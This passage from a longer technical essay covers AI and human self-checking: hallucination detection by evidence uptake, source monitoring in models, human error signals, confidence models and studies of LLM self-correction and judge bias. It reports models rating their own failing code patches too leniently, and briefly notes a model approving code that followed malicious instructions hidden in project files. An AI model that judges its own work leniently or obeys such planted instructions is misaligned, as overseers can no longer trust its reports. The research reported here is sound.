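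When the trained model writes an answer, there is no existing next token to compare its prediction with. The model samples one, probably "kg", which has a surprise of −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. The sampled token then becomes part of the input for everything that follows. In the theoretical essay *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, Barros (2025) notes the same contrast and points out that early mistakes can compound as a result.

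The surprise of a generated token can still help a checker find guesses. If the model had spread its probability over ten different numbers, whichever one it sampled would have high surprise, and the checker could flag it. But a habitual error has low surprise because the model assigns it a high probability, so surprise in the model's own text is a better sign of uncertainty than of error.

While the model writes, the chart is still in its context, and a tool can add new text that the model did not produce. But ordinary generation has no step that compares the draft with this material and corrects mismatches, unless a developer adds one or the model writes out the comparison. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the SRI alarm would work for language models because, in their view, these have no explicit model of the world from which to make predictions. They allow that an implicit one may emerge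 in training, but recommend checking outputs with external tools such as simulators and provers. An implicit model would be hard for developers to use because nobody can read off its predictions as an engineer can read a car's list of nearby objects.

### Measuring whether the answer depends on the evidence

If a strong prior makes a system ignore evidence, one could detect this by removing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, builds a detector partly on this idea. For language models, "hallucination" means a plausible statement that is unfaithful to the facts or the source, which is a looser use of the word than in psychiatry. The detector's main signal, "uptake", compares the probability of an answer A given the question Q and the supplied context C with its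 probability given the question alone. In practice, this is a difference of logarithms:

uptake ≈ log P(A | Q, C) − log P(A | Q)

High uptake means the context made the answer much more likely, while low uptake suggests the model would have given the same answer without it. Other signals measure whether the verdict on a claim changes when the detector paraphrases the claim, and whether a paraphrase contradicts the answer.

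Bhatt tested the detector on 100 hallucinations and 100 faithful answers from HaluBench, a benchmark of questions with supporting documents. A combination of the signals that needed no training had an AUROC of 0.80. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as riskier than a random faithful answer, so guessing would score 0.5. At the threshold that worked best on these same answers, the combination wrongly accepted 25% of the hallucinations and wrongly rejected 18% of the faithful answers. A trained classifier with additional signals reached an AUROC of 0.87.

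These results are preliminary. They come from a single author and a small sample of 200 answers, and the paper does not identify the language model behind the signals. The best version of the detector was right on 81.5% of those answers. The paper compares it with larger judges such as GPT-4o, which was right on 86.5%, but that figure comes from the full benchmark of about 15,000 answers.

One signal, the overlap between a model's explanations of why a claim was true, did not separate false claims from true ones. The detector collected several explanations of each claim, on the theory that they would be less consistent when the claim was false. Bhatt attributes the failure to the model taking the false claim as its starting point and reasoning consistently from there. Asking a model to justify its answer as a self-check has the same weakness.

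Uptake also cannot expose an answer that misreads the evidence, only one that ignores it, and a larger test would not change this. Without the chart, the hospital's model is very unlikely to write 308 mg, so the probability of that answer might rise from 0.1% to 90% when the chart is supplied. The uptake would be 6.8, which is very high, because the wrong dose depends on the chart. A correct answer can have low uptake, too. A model that names Paris as the capital of France will give that answer nearly the same probability with or without a document, so the uptake will be close to zero. The signals based on paraphrases might be better at catching the wrong dose, since a separate model compares the claims with the context.

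### Whether a model can tell its own words from the user's

A model that forgets where a statement came from may later treat its own mistake as something the user told it. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a test from human psychology to measure this in six open-weight models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4, and two sizes of Gemma 3 in two versions each. The models received word pairs, some complete and some missing the second word. The model repeated the second word if it was there and supplied one if it was missing. It then had to say whether the word had been given to it or was its own, and rate its confidence.

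When the question came straight after the pair, all six models recognised their own words every time. This was easy because the incomplete pair was still in the immediate context. They did worse on words the user had supplied. Llama 3.3 70B got all of these right when the task was spread over four turns, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma got 48%, about the same as guessing. Many of the errors began earlier, when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one.

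In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before they were asked about sources. Accuracy was 76% on external words but only 38% on the models' own words. They attributed the other 62% or so to the user, the only other possible answer. Most models could barely tell the two sources apart, and their mistakes came largely from a bias towards answering "external". Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception. People make the same kind of mistake on similar word lists, often remembering an imagined word as one they saw.

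Telling the models after each answer whether it was right removed the bias on average, bringing accuracy to 57% for both kinds of word, but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The small Gemma began to give systematically reversed answers. In the shorter conversations, Llama 3.3 70B became better at identifying sources, but it now tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so using its confidence to decide which answers to trust would have been worse than choosing at random.

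Results from word pairs may not apply to material as different as medical charts. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, so current frontier models may do better. Size alone will not guarantee this, since Llama 4, the largest of the six, did no better on several measures than much smaller models. The researchers also left the context length at the software's default setting. If the longer conversations exceeded it, the model would have lost access to some of the early words.

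When the conversation did fit, the evidence was available, because each original prompt showed either one word or two. The models failed at comparison, as did the Llama models that approved their own wrong solutions to mathematics problems. To avoid relying on the model's memory, an agent's builder can use ordinary code to label each entry in the agent's notes as it arrives. The entry "weight: 154 kg" would then carry a mark showing that the model wrote it and a pointer to the line of the chart it came from. The label does not correct the unit, but it signals that a later check should open the chart.

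## How people detect their own mistakes, and how much separate evidence that takes

The models in the word-pair tests often failed to tell their own words from the user's, even with the evidence in their context. People are much better at noticing one kind of mistake, a slip made in a hurry. Rabbitt (1966) gave people a rapid series of signals, each calling for one of four or ten possible responses. They corrected many errors without anyone pointing them out, and the corrections came 100 to 150 milliseconds (ms) sooner than comparable correct responses.

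*The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) describes a later experiment in which Rabbitt asked young adults to report each error they noticed. When they had a second before the next signal, they caught 79% of their errors, taking about 700 ms. When the next signal came after only 150 ms, they caught 56%, even though they were told to ignore it. Correcting an error was faster than reporting it, taking about 250 ms on average. In other experiments, corrections often followed within 20 ms of the wrong response. Nobody can see or feel a wrong key go down and react that quickly, so the correct response must already have been under way.

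### A brain signal at the moment of the slip

In the early 1990s researchers found a trace of this process in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a dip in voltage that begins around the time of the wrong response, often slightly before it, and peaks about 100 ms later. It is larger when people are told to put accuracy ahead of speed. A slower positive wave, the error positivity, follows a few hundred milliseconds after the response.

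The ERN and the error positivity seem to reflect different processes. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, discuss a task in which people had to look away from a target as soon as it appeared. Participants corrected every wrong eye movement but noticed only half of them. The ERN was equally large whether or not they noticed the error, but the error positivity appeared reliably only when they did.

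*Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates* (Fu, Sajad and colleagues, 2023) reviews recordings from single neurons in the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the brain's frontal lobes. The recordings come from macaques and from human patients, many of whom had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy. Some neurons fire more after an error than after a correct response, and others do the reverse. Their response is strongest about 100 ms after the wrong action, before any outside feedback. In the human recordings, the size of the error-related negativity (ERN) measured inside the brain predicts how fast these neurons fire.

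Fu and colleagues propose that the brain compares its selected action with a prediction of the action that would serve the current goal. Information about the selected action would come from a corollary discharge, an internal copy of the command to the muscles. In support of this, a patient without sensory feedback from the body still had a largely normal ERN, while damage to parts of the thalamus that probably carry the copied command abolished the ERN. Much of the proposed circuit remains untested.

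An experiment with fast typists distinguished this internal check from checking the result on the screen. The experimenters secretly corrected some typing errors on the screen and inserted errors into words that the typists had typed correctly. The typists accepted both the corrections and the inserted errors as their own work, but they slowed down only after errors they had actually typed. Their explicit judgements matched what was on the screen, so the slowing must have depended on other evidence.

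### Conflict between responses and evidence that comes late

*Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) suggests how the brain could detect an error without knowing the right answer. If it needed to know the right answer, it's hard to see why it would make the error at all. In this theory, part of the medial frontal cortex monitors conflict, which occurs when incompatible responses are active at the same time. For example, someone asked to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green will feel a pull towards saying "red". Brain scans show more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex on such trials than when the word and colour match.

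A simple way to measure conflict between two responses is to multiply their activations. Activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.09, while 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.42. A monitor can calculate this without knowing which response is correct.

Yeung and colleagues used a computer model to test whether conflict could explain the ERN. They simulated a task in which people respond to the middle letter of a display such as SSHSS and ignore the others. The outer letters can trigger the wrong response before people have fully processed the middle letter. Processing then continues and activates the correct response, so both are active just after the mistake.

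Critics had objected that difficult displays should then produce something like an ERN after correct responses too, which researchers usually don't find. But in the model, conflict on correct trials occurs almost entirely before the response, so the critics were looking for its effect at the wrong time. Yeung and colleagues ran an EEG experiment that confirmed their predictions about an earlier wave, the N2. The model also reproduced the finding that the ERN is larger for errors on easy displays such as HHHHH, where every letter supports the correct response.

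Later recordings from human neurons complicate this account. According to Fu and colleagues, the neurons that react to conflict before a person responds differ from those that react to it afterwards and from those that react to errors. Conflict may be enough to detect many slips, as the simulations suggest, but the brain probably has more than one signal it can use.

The other main explanation is that evidence keeps arriving after the choice. Rabbitt compared this to a committee that announces its decision before all the votes are in, then discovers its mistake if the later votes change the result. Consistent with this, people correct more of their errors when the stimulus stays visible longer.

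In many models of quick decisions, people add up noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two limits, each of which corresponds to a choice. Noise sometimes carries the total to the wrong limit. If people keep adding evidence after that, it will on average favour the correct choice, so the total will tend to drift back. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment in which people moved a handle left or right to match the direction of a cloud of moving dots. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved, but people sometimes changed direction mid-movement, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong. They could only have been using evidence that had reached their eyes before they moved but had not yet affected the choice.

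The two explanations are therefore less opposed than they seem. In the simulations, the conflict after an error exists because late evidence has activated the correct response. Neither mechanism would detect an error that comes from misunderstanding the instructions. Someone who wrongly thinks that H calls for the right hand will only become surer of the wrong response as processing continues, and no conflict will arise.

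### Three models of judging one's own choice

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) gives a mathematical account of how much separate evidence a self-judgement needs. Suppose a person must judge whether dots are moving right (state 1) or left (state −1), and both are equally likely. The evidence behind the choice is a number, X_act, and the person chooses right if it is positive and left otherwise. The evidence behind the person's judgement of that choice is X_conf. In an AI system, X_act would be the generator's evidence and X_conf the checker's. Confidence is the probability that the choice was correct, given X_conf and the choice itself.

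In the first-order model, X_conf and X_act are the same number. If X_act varies around the true state with a standard deviation of 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(right | X_act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2·X_act))

This probability is above 0.5 whenever X_act is positive, which is also when the person chooses right. By symmetry, "left" is the more probable state whenever the person chooses left. Confidence in either choice is therefore

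confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2·|X_act|))

and it can never fall below 0.5. Suppose the dots are moving right, but noise makes X_act −0.3. The person chooses left with a confidence of 65%. Evidence that would condemn this choice would have to be positive, and if X_act had been positive the person would have chosen right in the first place.

Such a system can still be unsure. If it referred every choice it made with less than 70% confidence to someone else, it would refer 51% of its errors and 15% of its correct choices. Yeung and Summerfield describe monkeys that did something similar. When the dots were hard to read, the monkeys often took a small but certain reward instead of gambling on their own judgement. Referring uncertain choices is useful when errors come from noise, because the evidence is then often close to zero, but not when they come from habit.

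The post-decision model adds a new sample of evidence after the choice, so that X_conf = X_act + X_new. If X_new is 1.2 in the same example, the total becomes 0.9, which makes it 86% likely that the dots are moving right. Confidence in the choice of left drops to 14%, and the person can recognise the error.

In the second-order model, X_act and X_conf are separate samples whose noise has a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, the noise in one sample gives no information about the noise in the other. If ρ is 1 and both samples are equally noisy, they are identical, and the model is equivalent to the first-order model. The person doesn't have direct access to X_act, but does know which choice it led to and how reliable such choices usually are. According to Fleming and Daw, judging one's own decision in this way takes the same calculation as judging somebody else's.

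### What the correlation does to a checker

Let the true state be 1 and both noise levels be 1. The generator is wrong when X_act is negative, which happens 16% of the time. Now take a simple checker that objects whenever its own sample, X_conf, points to the other answer. The properties of the normal distribution give these results:

| ρ | Errors caught | Correct choices rejected | Right verdicts | Correct among accepted choices |
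|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 11% | 84% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 5% | 84% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 84% |

As the correlation rises, the checker catches fewer errors but also rejects fewer correct answers, because a checker with nearly the same evidence as the generator rarely disagrees with it. The share of right verdicts stays at 84% throughout, because a verdict is right exactly when X_conf is positive, and the correlation doesn't change how often that happens.

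For every ρ below 1, half of the objections are mistaken. When two equally reliable samples disagree, as with the two humidity sensors, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. It is a good reason to look for more evidence, but replacing the generator's answer with the checker's would leave the accuracy at 84%.

The full second-order model does better because it also reasons from the action taken. At ρ = 0, the generator is right 84% of the time, so before the checker looks at its own sample the odds on the choice are 5.3 to 1. With that sample included, they become

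odds that the choice is right = 5.3 × e^(2s)

where s is X_conf, counted as positive if it agrees with the choice and negative if it disagrees. The odds fall below even only when s is less than −0.83, so a weak contrary sample no longer triggers an objection. This checker catches only 57% of errors, but it rejects just 3% of correct choices, and 90% of its verdicts are right. About three quarters of its objections are justified.

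The simple checker is the same model with a stricter threshold, since it in effect objects whenever confidence is below 84%. The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For a drug dose, an unnecessary query usually does less harm than an overdose, so the stricter threshold would probably make sense.

With the same two independent samples, the post-decision model does slightly better than the second-order model, catching 67% of errors with about 3% false rejections. It retains the strength of the generator's original evidence, whereas the second-order model has only the resulting choice. In principle, then, a checker benefits from seeing the generator's evidence as well as its answer, if it weights that evidence correctly.

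The second-order model predicts that people will judge themselves better after acting than before, because the action carries information about X_act. Wokke, Achoui and Cleeremans (2020), in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, asked people whether most of the dots on a screen were red or green, and had them rate their confidence either before or after pressing the key. Ratings made after the key press separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently, although accuracy on the colours was unchanged. The effect was weak in each of two small experiments and stronger when the researchers pooled them. This gives the prediction some support, but the action seems to add only a little.

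Researchers disagree about how the correlation ρ affects self-judgement. Fleming and Daw mention a model of memory in which a higher correlation improves it, because confidence then follows performance more closely. Both effects are plausible, since a checker can recognise that the generator's evidence was weak if it shares that evidence, and that the evidence was wrong if it has some of its own.

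A checker can also be wrong about ρ. Suppose X_conf is 1 and agrees with the choice. If the checker assumes that its sample is independent of the generator's, it will be 97.5% confident. But if its sample is a copy of the generator's, the agreement adds no evidence, and its confidence should be 88%. A language model that becomes more confident in its answer after rereading it may be making this mistake.

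### Where a self-check can get its evidence

A self-check can reveal that an answer is probably wrong only if judging the answer differs in some way from generating it. One possible difference is a partly separate sample of evidence, such as the log of the ward's scale in the hospital example. The separation doesn't have to be complete, since the simple checker in the table catches most errors even at ρ = 0.5.

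A model can also detect an error using evidence it processes after answering. A model that writes down a dose as soon as it has read the patient's weight, and only then reads the height and body mass index, is like a person who acts before processing all the available evidence. The height and body mass index were available from the start, but the answer did not use them. More computation can help in the same way if the answer was hasty, for instance when a model works through a calculation whose result it had guessed. If the answer already used everything in the chart, examining the chart for longer will help much less.

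A checker can also use knowledge of how the generator tends to fail. In the earlier example, a value of −0.3 led to a choice of left. If past cases have shown that the generator's evidence is 0.5 too low on average, the corrected value is 0.2, which makes it 60% likely that the dots are moving right. The checker can then judge the choice wrong from the same evidence the generator used. In the hospital, if past cases showed that the model often misreads one chart layout, that would be a good reason to reject a dose taken from such a chart, even if the calculation looked perfect.

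Sampling gives language models one way around the first-order limit that the model of human choice leaves out, because a sampled output can go against the model's own evidence. If a model gives "lb" a probability of 60% and "kg" 40%, it will still write "kg" four times in ten, and rechecking the same probabilities would count against "kg". This helps with random slips but not with habitual errors.

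### What quick choices leave out

These experiments mostly use brief choices between two options. Fu and colleagues point out that participants in tasks like the letter task always have the information they need to respond correctly. They make mistakes because they are in a hurry. Yeung and Summerfield note that when the evidence itself is poor, people are often unsure but rarely certain that they have made a mistake. The high detection rates in Rabbitt's experiments therefore apply to slips and shouldn't be generalized to misreadings or false beliefs.

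Fleming and Daw's calculations also assume, for simplicity, that the noise is Gaussian, both states are equally likely, and the person has already learned the task. They further assume that the checker weighs its evidence correctly, so a language model could do much worse than a given ρ allows.

Long reasoning also has a different structure. Yeung and Summerfield give the example of someone cycling along a winding lane, who continuously makes small adjustments, with no single moment when deciding ends and judging begins. A long calculation or an agent's work on a program also involves hundreds of small decisions that depend on earlier ones. If the fifth step contains a mistake, the next fifty may provide evidence against it, or they may all build on it and make it look better supported. A single correlation between two samples can't represent this. These experiments also don't show how well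 people judge whole arguments, their own or someone else's, where the mistake may be a premise they have believed for years.

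## Choosing where the check runs: same answer, later turn or fresh context

A developer can have a language model check an answer while the model is still writing it, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a fresh context. The weights are the same in all three cases, but the results can differ a lot.

### The early debate about self-correction

Two methods introduced in 2023 made self-critique popular, and the papers on both reported gains. Self-Refine prompts a model to criticise its own response and write a better one. Reflexion makes an agent describe what went wrong in a failed attempt and keep the description for the next attempt. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, point out that Reflexion relies on signals from outside the model, such as the results of running a program's tests, while Self-Refine uses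 only the model's own feedback.

Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues tested revision without outside signals. Models answered a question, criticised their answer when asked, and revised it. The request for criticism gave no hint of what was wrong. The models often did worse after revising than before, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

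An outside signal helps because it keeps the model from changing correct answers. An agent will stop revising a program that has passed its tests, but a model relying on its own judgment will sometimes "correct" an answer that was already right. Some of the early gains may also have come mostly from the extra attempt that revision gives the model, rather than from self-criticism. A fair comparison would allow the same number of attempts without revision.

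Researchers have since begun to test error detection separately from correction, and have usually found detection to be the weaker step. Developers have also begun to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer and often correct themselves along the way.

### When a round of revision helps

Let a be the model's accuracy before revision, c the share of wrong answers that a round of revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Afterwards the model still has the right answers it didn't spoil, plus the wrong ones it fixed:

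new accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

Suppose c is 0.2 and h is 0.03. A model that starts at 90% accuracy drops to 89.3%, because it spoils 2.7 answers in every hundred and fixes only 2. With the same c and h, a model that starts at 50% rises to 58.5%. Revision helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than ah, which is the same as

a < c / (c + h)

If these rates stayed the same from round to round, repeated revision would bring any model towards a limit of 87%, including one that started higher. This may explain some of the disagreement among early studies, since the same procedure can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

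Both rates depend on the checker, because the model replaces an answer only after rejecting it. The replacement may fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one, so a checker that never rejects a right answer can do no harm. Llama 3.1 70B rejected none of its right answers when it judged its own solutions to 500 mathematics problems, but it rejected only 15 of its 115 wrong ones. Revising those 15 would have raised its accuracy from 77% to at most 80%.

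Samanta and colleagues had eight open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families run the whole process themselves on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model wrote its reasoning one step at a time and then judged whether the answer was right. If it rejected the answer, it looked for the first wrong step and resumed from the point before it.

The models rejected 68% of their wrong answers, but also 33% of their right ones. For the whole process, the paper reports 10.9% for right answers made wrong and 6.2% for wrong answers made right, but it is unclear what these are percentages of. The caption describes them as shares of the initially right and initially wrong answers, respectively, which would make h 0.109 and c 0.062. Revision would then lower the accuracy of any model that started above 36%. Elsewhere the paper subtracts such figures from each other,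 which makes sense only if both are shares of the same total. In that case, accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points.

Sampling nine verdicts on each answer and combining them under several voting rules made the checker stricter or more lenient, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a single objection was enough to trigger revision, the process broke 21.4% and fixed 8.1%. It broke 6.0% and fixed 3.5% when all nine verdicts had to be objections.

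How the process ended was more informative:

| How the process ended | Broken | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepted its latest answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The model rejected the answer but could not find a wrong step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The model ran out of attempts | 77.4% | 5.4% |

When a model marks an answer wrong but cannot locate the error, the answer is often correct. Samanta and colleagues therefore restored the original answer whenever the process ended in either of the last two ways. With this rule, revision fixed more answers than it broke in nearly every round and beat Self-Refine on every model except the smallest. But they chose the rule after seeing which endings made answers worse, apparently on the same benchmarks, so it should be tested on new questions.

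When the researchers instead used the known answers to decide which solutions needed revision, accuracy rose by 20–40%. Right answers were never revised, so h was zero. Some of the gain also came from having several attempts, because the process stopped as soon as it reached a right answer. Samanta and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method corrects errors or just samples new answers in a more organised way.

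### The same error in the model's text and in the user's

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it doesn't know the right answer or because it doesn't use what it knows. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in the model's own answer, which the model could continue, or in the user's message, to which the model replied. The model was not asked to look for mistakes in either version.

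Some of the questions were trivial, such as which letter comes after A. Others were school word problems with an error planted in the solution, or harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text ÷ accuracy with it in the user's message)

where accuracy is how often the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On the trivial questions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own text, which is a blind spot of 57%. Its average over the three sets was 41.4%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

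Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, almost level with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. "Wait" gives no information about the mistake, so these models must already have contained the knowledge to correct it.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. The typical answer in ordinary instruction datasets contains no words like "wait" or "hold on" that signal a correction, so a model trained on these answers rarely sees a writer correct an error. A typical example written by a reasoning model contains dozens of such words. Consistent with this, reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better when the error was in their own text. The Qwen3 models, which have an optional thinking mode, still had a blind spot when that mode was off.

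Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the tests measure something like c and give no information about h. A developer who adds "Wait" to every answer should also count the right answers that the change makes wrong.

The effect was much smaller for the models' own errors. Tsui took wrong answers from three small models, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3–10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many of their errors the models could have corrected, because a reply can also fail when the model detects the mistake but can't solve the problem. Still, a model probably has the knowledge to correct a planted error, which is often one it would not have made, while its own errors are more likely to come from gaps in its knowledge. The 64.5% figure is therefore a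 poor guide to how much a developer would gain by moving a model's answer into a user's message.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Silver and colleagues are more optimistic about models correcting themselves as they write. They stopped seven models 100 tokens into solving mathematics problems. Another model then altered each unfinished solution, for instance by moving a decimal point or changing a multiplication to a division. The original model continued as if it had written the altered text.

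On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, interference lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy only from 96.4% to 89.3%. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no special reasoning training, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and Command R7B, a much smaller model, fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Some of the ordinary models corrected the error openly, writing that the problem gave a discount of 30% and they had used 50%. Others returned to the right figure without comment.

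These results are closer to Tsui's than they first appear, because in both studies ordinary models recovered from some errors but missed many others, while R1 recovered from most. Differences between the tasks could also have affected the rates. Tsui planted errors in school problems and made sure they led to wrong answers, whereas Silver and colleagues altered unfinished solutions. The original question also remained in the context, so a model could compare a changed figure with it. The researchers warn that such artificial errors may be easier to notice than a model's own.

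The reasoning model QwQ 32B Preview was correct 66.4% of the time when continuing its own altered text, but only 24.0% of the time when continuing text that another model had started. Its self-questioning seems to depend on the writing style that usually accompanies it, so putting a model's work in an unfamiliar format could weaken a useful self-check.

### Rating work that is already finished

A reasoning model may correct itself well while working and still judge the result too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models, the newest from August 2025. In one experiment, a model wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for real bug reports and rated how likely they were to be correct. The researchers then ran the project's own tests to see which patches worked.

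The model rated its patches in the same turn it wrote them, in a later turn, and in a fresh context where the patch was part of the user's message. The AUROC, the chance that a passing patch gets a higher rating than a failing one, was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. The model therefore misranked about 1 pair in 100 in a fresh context and about 11 in 100 in the same turn.

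Most of the difference came from higher ratings for failing patches. A cut-off chosen from fresh-context ratings would therefore let through more failing patches if the model rated them in the same turn. In one setting of another experiment, the biased placement made the model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a project's files.

Developers could easily miss this bias if they test a self-check on code the model didn't write. When a model rated another model's patches, AUROC was 0.99 in every placement tested, but the check is less reliable when a model judges its own patches.

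The experiment gives better evidence about the differences between placements than about the absolute level of accuracy. An AUROC of 0.99 is far better than most self-checks achieve; the vision models that judged their own answers about medical images in a fresh context accepted 71% of the wrong ones. There is also some doubt about which model produced the code results, because the rater is Claude Sonnet 4 in the paper's text but GPT-5 in a figure caption. Changing the amount of reasoning had no consistent effect on the bias when Claude Sonnet 4 rated the security risk of code.

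### Does it matter who the checker thinks the author is?

Khullar and colleagues tested whether this happens because the model goes easy on work it knows to be its own. They kept the patch in a fresh context and varied only the author named in the prompt. Naming the model itself, another model, or no author usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of 10. The ratings measured the security risk of insecure patches, so the effect on judgements of correctness could be different.

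The researchers conclude that the bias comes from having produced the work earlier in the same conversation. Telling the model that it wrote the work does not recreate that history. They compare the effect to commitment bias, the human tendency to defend a course of action after choosing it, but leave the mechanism inside the model to future work.

Tsui's results complicate this explanation. The model was much worse at correcting errors when they appeared in its own turn, even though it had never produced them. But in the code experiment, placing another model's patch in the rater's turn had little effect. One possible reason is that Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, while Tsui let the model continue without asking for anything. The request may have had the same effect as "Wait", making the model re-examine text it would otherwise have left alone. If so, an explicit request to check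 reduces the blind spot, but the model remains more lenient towards work it actually wrote.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) found that labels do affect the scores models give. It tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so its writing style could not reveal which selection was its own. The models then scored selections labelled either as their own or as another language model's, and some of the labels were false.

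Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own, regardless of who had made it. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. Without labels, judges still appeared to prefer their own selections, but this preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges whose ratings on every criterion fell mostly on two neighbouring scores.

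The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues could call such a shift small because placing the work in the model's own turn had a much larger effect. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

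Neither of Chae and colleagues' tasks had a right answer, so their results don't show whether authorship labels make judges less accurate. Most judges were stricter when told that another model wrote the work. But if the label lowers the scores of good and bad work equally, a developer could get the same effect more simply by raising the pass mark and not telling the checker who wrote the work.

### What each placement gains and loses

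A model that checks its work within the same answer can catch an error before later steps build on it, while it still has all its evidence. This suits reasoning models, which already correct themselves as they work. But evidence from coding tasks suggests that such a check is a poor basis for the final decision to accept the answer.

A later turn lets the developer ask a direct question, and it takes little extra computation because the system can reuse its processing of the earlier conversation. The model also has the user's request and any documents. But the answer is still presented as the model's own, along with the reasoning that led to it, and asking again may not help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on finding 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections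 that were justified, was 21.7% for a second review in the same session and 28.6% for a review in a fresh session.

A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to show a real difference. This is weak evidence against fresh contexts. Song worked alone, could not verify the records of the same-model reviews, and had to discard one set. Planted errors are also a poor test of whether a model is lenient towards its own mistakes, because the model didn't make the planted ones.

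A fresh context uses more computation because the checker has to process the material again, and it has only what the developer supplies. In Song's experiment, fresh reviewers given the original request and the finished work did no better than those given only the finished work. But a reviewer without the request cannot detect that an answer solves the wrong problem. For the hospital's drug dose, the fresh context should include the doctor's request and the original chart but not the model's notes, because one of them contains "weight: 154 kg".

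A fresh context removes the model's commitment to its earlier answer but leaves the beliefs and reading habits behind it. In a follow-up study with the same planted errors, Song found that two fresh reviews by the original model together caught 42.7% of them. Replacing one of the two with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so some or all of the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer. Still, the result suggests that a developer running two fresh reviews should consider giving one to another model.

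## Reading error signals inside a model

A checker in a fresh context still judges only text. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the activations, the numbers its layers compute as it writes. These may show how the model checks an answer, and whether there are internal signs of an error that don't appear in its text.

### Tracing a computation

The layers of a language model run in a fixed order. For each token, the model keeps a running set of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Layer 12 can use only what layers 1 to 11 have produced, at the current token or at earlier ones. It cannot use a result that first appears in layer 22 unless the model writes the result down, because written text goes back in at the first layer.

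Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a model affect its verdict. They run the model on two nearly identical prompts, one that it labels "valid" and one that it labels "invalid". Then they rerun the "valid" prompt, but replace one part's activations with those from the "invalid" run. If the verdict moves towards "invalid", that part affects the verdict. Repeating this throughout the model yields a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that reproduces the behaviour when the researchers replace everything else with uninformative values.

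### A check that runs before the answer is ready

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) used a faster approximation of this method on four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The prompts followed eight templates. A typical prompt would say that Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more, that 5 + 8 = 13, and that Jane therefore has 13 apples. The model then had to complete the sentence "The above reasoning is". The faulty versions had a wrong number in either the sum or the final statement. A model got credit for a pair of prompts only if it rejected the faulty version and accepted the correct one.

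Less than 0.1% of each model's connections were enough to reproduce its verdicts. These circuits were similar in all four models and relied on attention heads in the lower to middle layers, which the researchers call consistency heads. They respond when the digits in the sum match the digits in the final statement. If the text says "5 + 8 = 16" and then says Jane has 13 apples, only the first digits match.

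Comparing digits this way involves no addition, so it should miss the error when the same wrong number appears twice. The researchers tested this with prompts that included both the equation 5 + 8 = 16 and the statement that Jane has 16 apples.

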